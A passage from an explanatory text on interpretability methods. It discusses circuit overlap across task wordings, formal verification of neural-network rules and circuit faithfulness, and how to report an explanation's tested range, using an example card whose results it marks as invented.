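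Wu and colleagues tested whether models with fewer nonzero weights use the same circuit for differently worded versions of a task. The circuits for different wordings overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell. But circuits for entirely different tasks also overlapped more, to a similar extent for one of the two tasks studied. The increase may therefore mean only that small circuits have to share parts. Without the comparison between tasks, it would have looked like evidence that the different wordings share a mechanism.

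Wording is the easiest condition of use to vary. Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small using several sentence patterns. The circuits they found fell into two groups by pattern, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, they patched a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs from one sentence into another, where it encouraged singular verbs instead, which puts the second sentence well outside the repair's range.

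They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be worded in endless ways. That seems too pessimistic. If the wordings fall into a few groups, a sample from each may be enough. Little overlap also doesn't always mean a different mechanism. Rai and colleagues found a typical overlap of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so transfer is the better test of whether the mechanism is the same.

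Running the same questions with and without written reasoning or tools, several times each, tests whether the explanation still holds. If errors in immediate answers disappear when the model writes out its steps, a rule about those errors no longer predicts the final answers, though it may still apply within each step. For example, a model that cannot carry twice in one step might do well at addition by writing one column at a time, but still fail whenever a single step requires two carries. Tools make a bigger difference because the model no longer has to do the arithmetic itself.

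### Proving a range instead of sampling it

All of these tests check only a sample of the range. If a rule holds in 300 randomly chosen cases, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in no more than 1 per cent of cases of that kind (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but any exceptions could be anywhere in the range. For small networks, researchers can prove that a rule has no exceptions.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for rules of the form

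for every input *X*: if σ(*X*), then *P*(*F*(*X*))

where *F* is the network, *P* is a property of its output, and σ is a pattern stating which of its units are on or off. A unit is off when its weighted sum is zero or negative, in which case it outputs zero.

Their example is a network with two inputs. Its first two units compute *a* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *b* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. The next two compute 0.5*a* − 0.2*b* and −0.5*a* + 0.1*b*, and the network predicts class 1 if the first of these outputs is larger. If *a* is on and *b* is off, the next two units receive 0.5*a*, which is positive, and −0.5*a*, which is negative, so the second is off and the network predicts class 1. This argument covers every input with *x*₁ − *x*₂ > 0 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 0.

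| Input | *a* | *b* | Class | Covered by the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | on | off | 1 | yes |
| (0, −1) | on | off | 1 | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | 1 | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | 2 | no |

The proof guarantees the outcome inside the region but does not show what happens outside it. This kind of proof would show a failure only if *P* were a wrong output and were known to be wrong throughout the region.

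Larger networks need a program called a verifier. One method computes upper and lower limits for each unit in turn. If *x*₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and *x*₂ is between −2 and −1.5, then *a* is between 2 and 3 and *b* is off. The first of the two final units is then between 1 and 1.5 and the second is exactly 0, so the class is 1 for every input in those ranges. The limits can be too loose to prove a true claim. If *x* is between 0 and 1, treating the two terms of *x* − *x* separately gives a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Exact methods avoid this by considering which units are on or off, but *n* units have up to 2ⁿ such patterns.

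Gopinath and colleagues applied an exact verifier to a drone collision-avoidance network with 300 hidden units, which allow about 10⁹⁰ possible on/off patterns. They found a rule that a certain pattern in the fifth layer, which fitted 109,417 of their 384,221 example inputs, implied the output "clear of conflict". After narrowing the pattern twice, they proved the rule within five minutes. A direct proof of one safety property over a large region was still unfinished after 12 hours.

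More recent work extends such proofs to circuits. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier searches a region of inputs for one where the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. If none exists, the circuit is faithful throughout the region. They remove components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. For comparison, they repeat this removal process but check only sampled inputs.

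| Images | Sampled circuits faithful throughout the region | Time per sampled circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

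The proved circuits were only slightly larger. For the photographs, they averaged 19 components instead of 16. Hadad and colleagues also proved circuits faithful when the values outside the circuit are replaced with any values in a continuous range. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements met that standard. These proofs address the dependence on replacements that Geng and colleagues found, but only within the proved range.

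The regions are small neighbourhoods of particular images, so a proof about one photograph of a ship does not apply to most other photographs of ships. Computing time also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. *FAME* (2026) uses limits of the kind described above to explain a ResNet that classifies small photographs, where exact methods are intractable. Its explanations may include more of the input than necessary, and it estimates how much more. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the computation needed for proofs by using models that add up the outputs of small networks, each of which takes only one feature as input. It acknowledges that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. For large language models, sampling remains the practical option.

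### Does a narrow explanation only redescribe the data?

One could object that a rule with a small enough range is just a summary of the results that led to it. An engineer who sees the adder fail on 20 sums could offer a list of those sums as the explanation. The list is accurate, but it doesn't predict how the adder will do on any other sum.

Now suppose that in all 20 sums the tens digits add to 9 and the units produce a carry. The rule that such sums fail covers 36,450 of the 810,000 possible pairs of three-digit numbers (81 × 10 × 45), of which the engineer has seen 20. This is only 4.5 per cent of pairs, but any of the more than 36,000 new cases could disprove the rule. That is a good reply to the objection, provided that somebody tests some of them.

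A rule can predict failures without identifying their cause, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. The real cause might be some other feature the failing sums share, such as large digits. The engineer should also take a failing sum, change a tens digit so that the column no longer adds to 9, and check whether the answer becomes right. The engineer can predict the result of that change from the rule, but not from a list of failures.

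The objection holds if someone sets the range after seeing the results. If the rule fails on a new sum and the engineer excludes that sum, no result could count against the rule. Wu and colleagues come close to this problem when they suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that use the same circuit. By that definition, a circuit could never fail to cover its task. The engineer has to define the range by properties that can be checked before running the model, such as the digits or the length of a list. If a test leads the engineer to change the range, the new range needs new tests.

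Even a proven rule may cover very few inputs. Gopinath and colleagues note that a pattern specifying every unit in the network may fit only the input it came from and a few near-copies. A rule based on that pattern is certain to hold, but we can use it to answer hardly any what-if questions.

Splitting a task into narrower and narrower rules needs a control for the same reason. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections mattered most for each one, found a separate circuit for every group, and compared the results with those from random groups. Of the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, four showed a clear division between the variants in the groups' circuits, compared with two when the groups were random. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than chance, so it gives little reason to think that those variants need separate explanations.

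### A form for reporting an explanation

An explanation card lists the limits of one decision. An explanation of a failure needs a similar record, including the tests where the rule did badly. The results in this example are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure and foil | Asked for 147 + 255, the model answers 302 rather than 402. It does so in 20 of 20 runs, answering at once. |
| Change | Replacing 255 with 245 leads to the right answer, 392, in 20 of 20 runs. |
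| Rule | The model carries from the units column and from no other. |
| Range tested | The rule predicts 194 of 200 new answers for two three-digit numbers, and 189 of 200 when the same network is trained from different starting weights. It predicts only 61 of 100 for three numbers. It fails when the model writes out its steps, because the model then carries correctly. |
| Range untested | Numbers with more than three digits, larger networks, use of a calculator, and sums worded as questions. |
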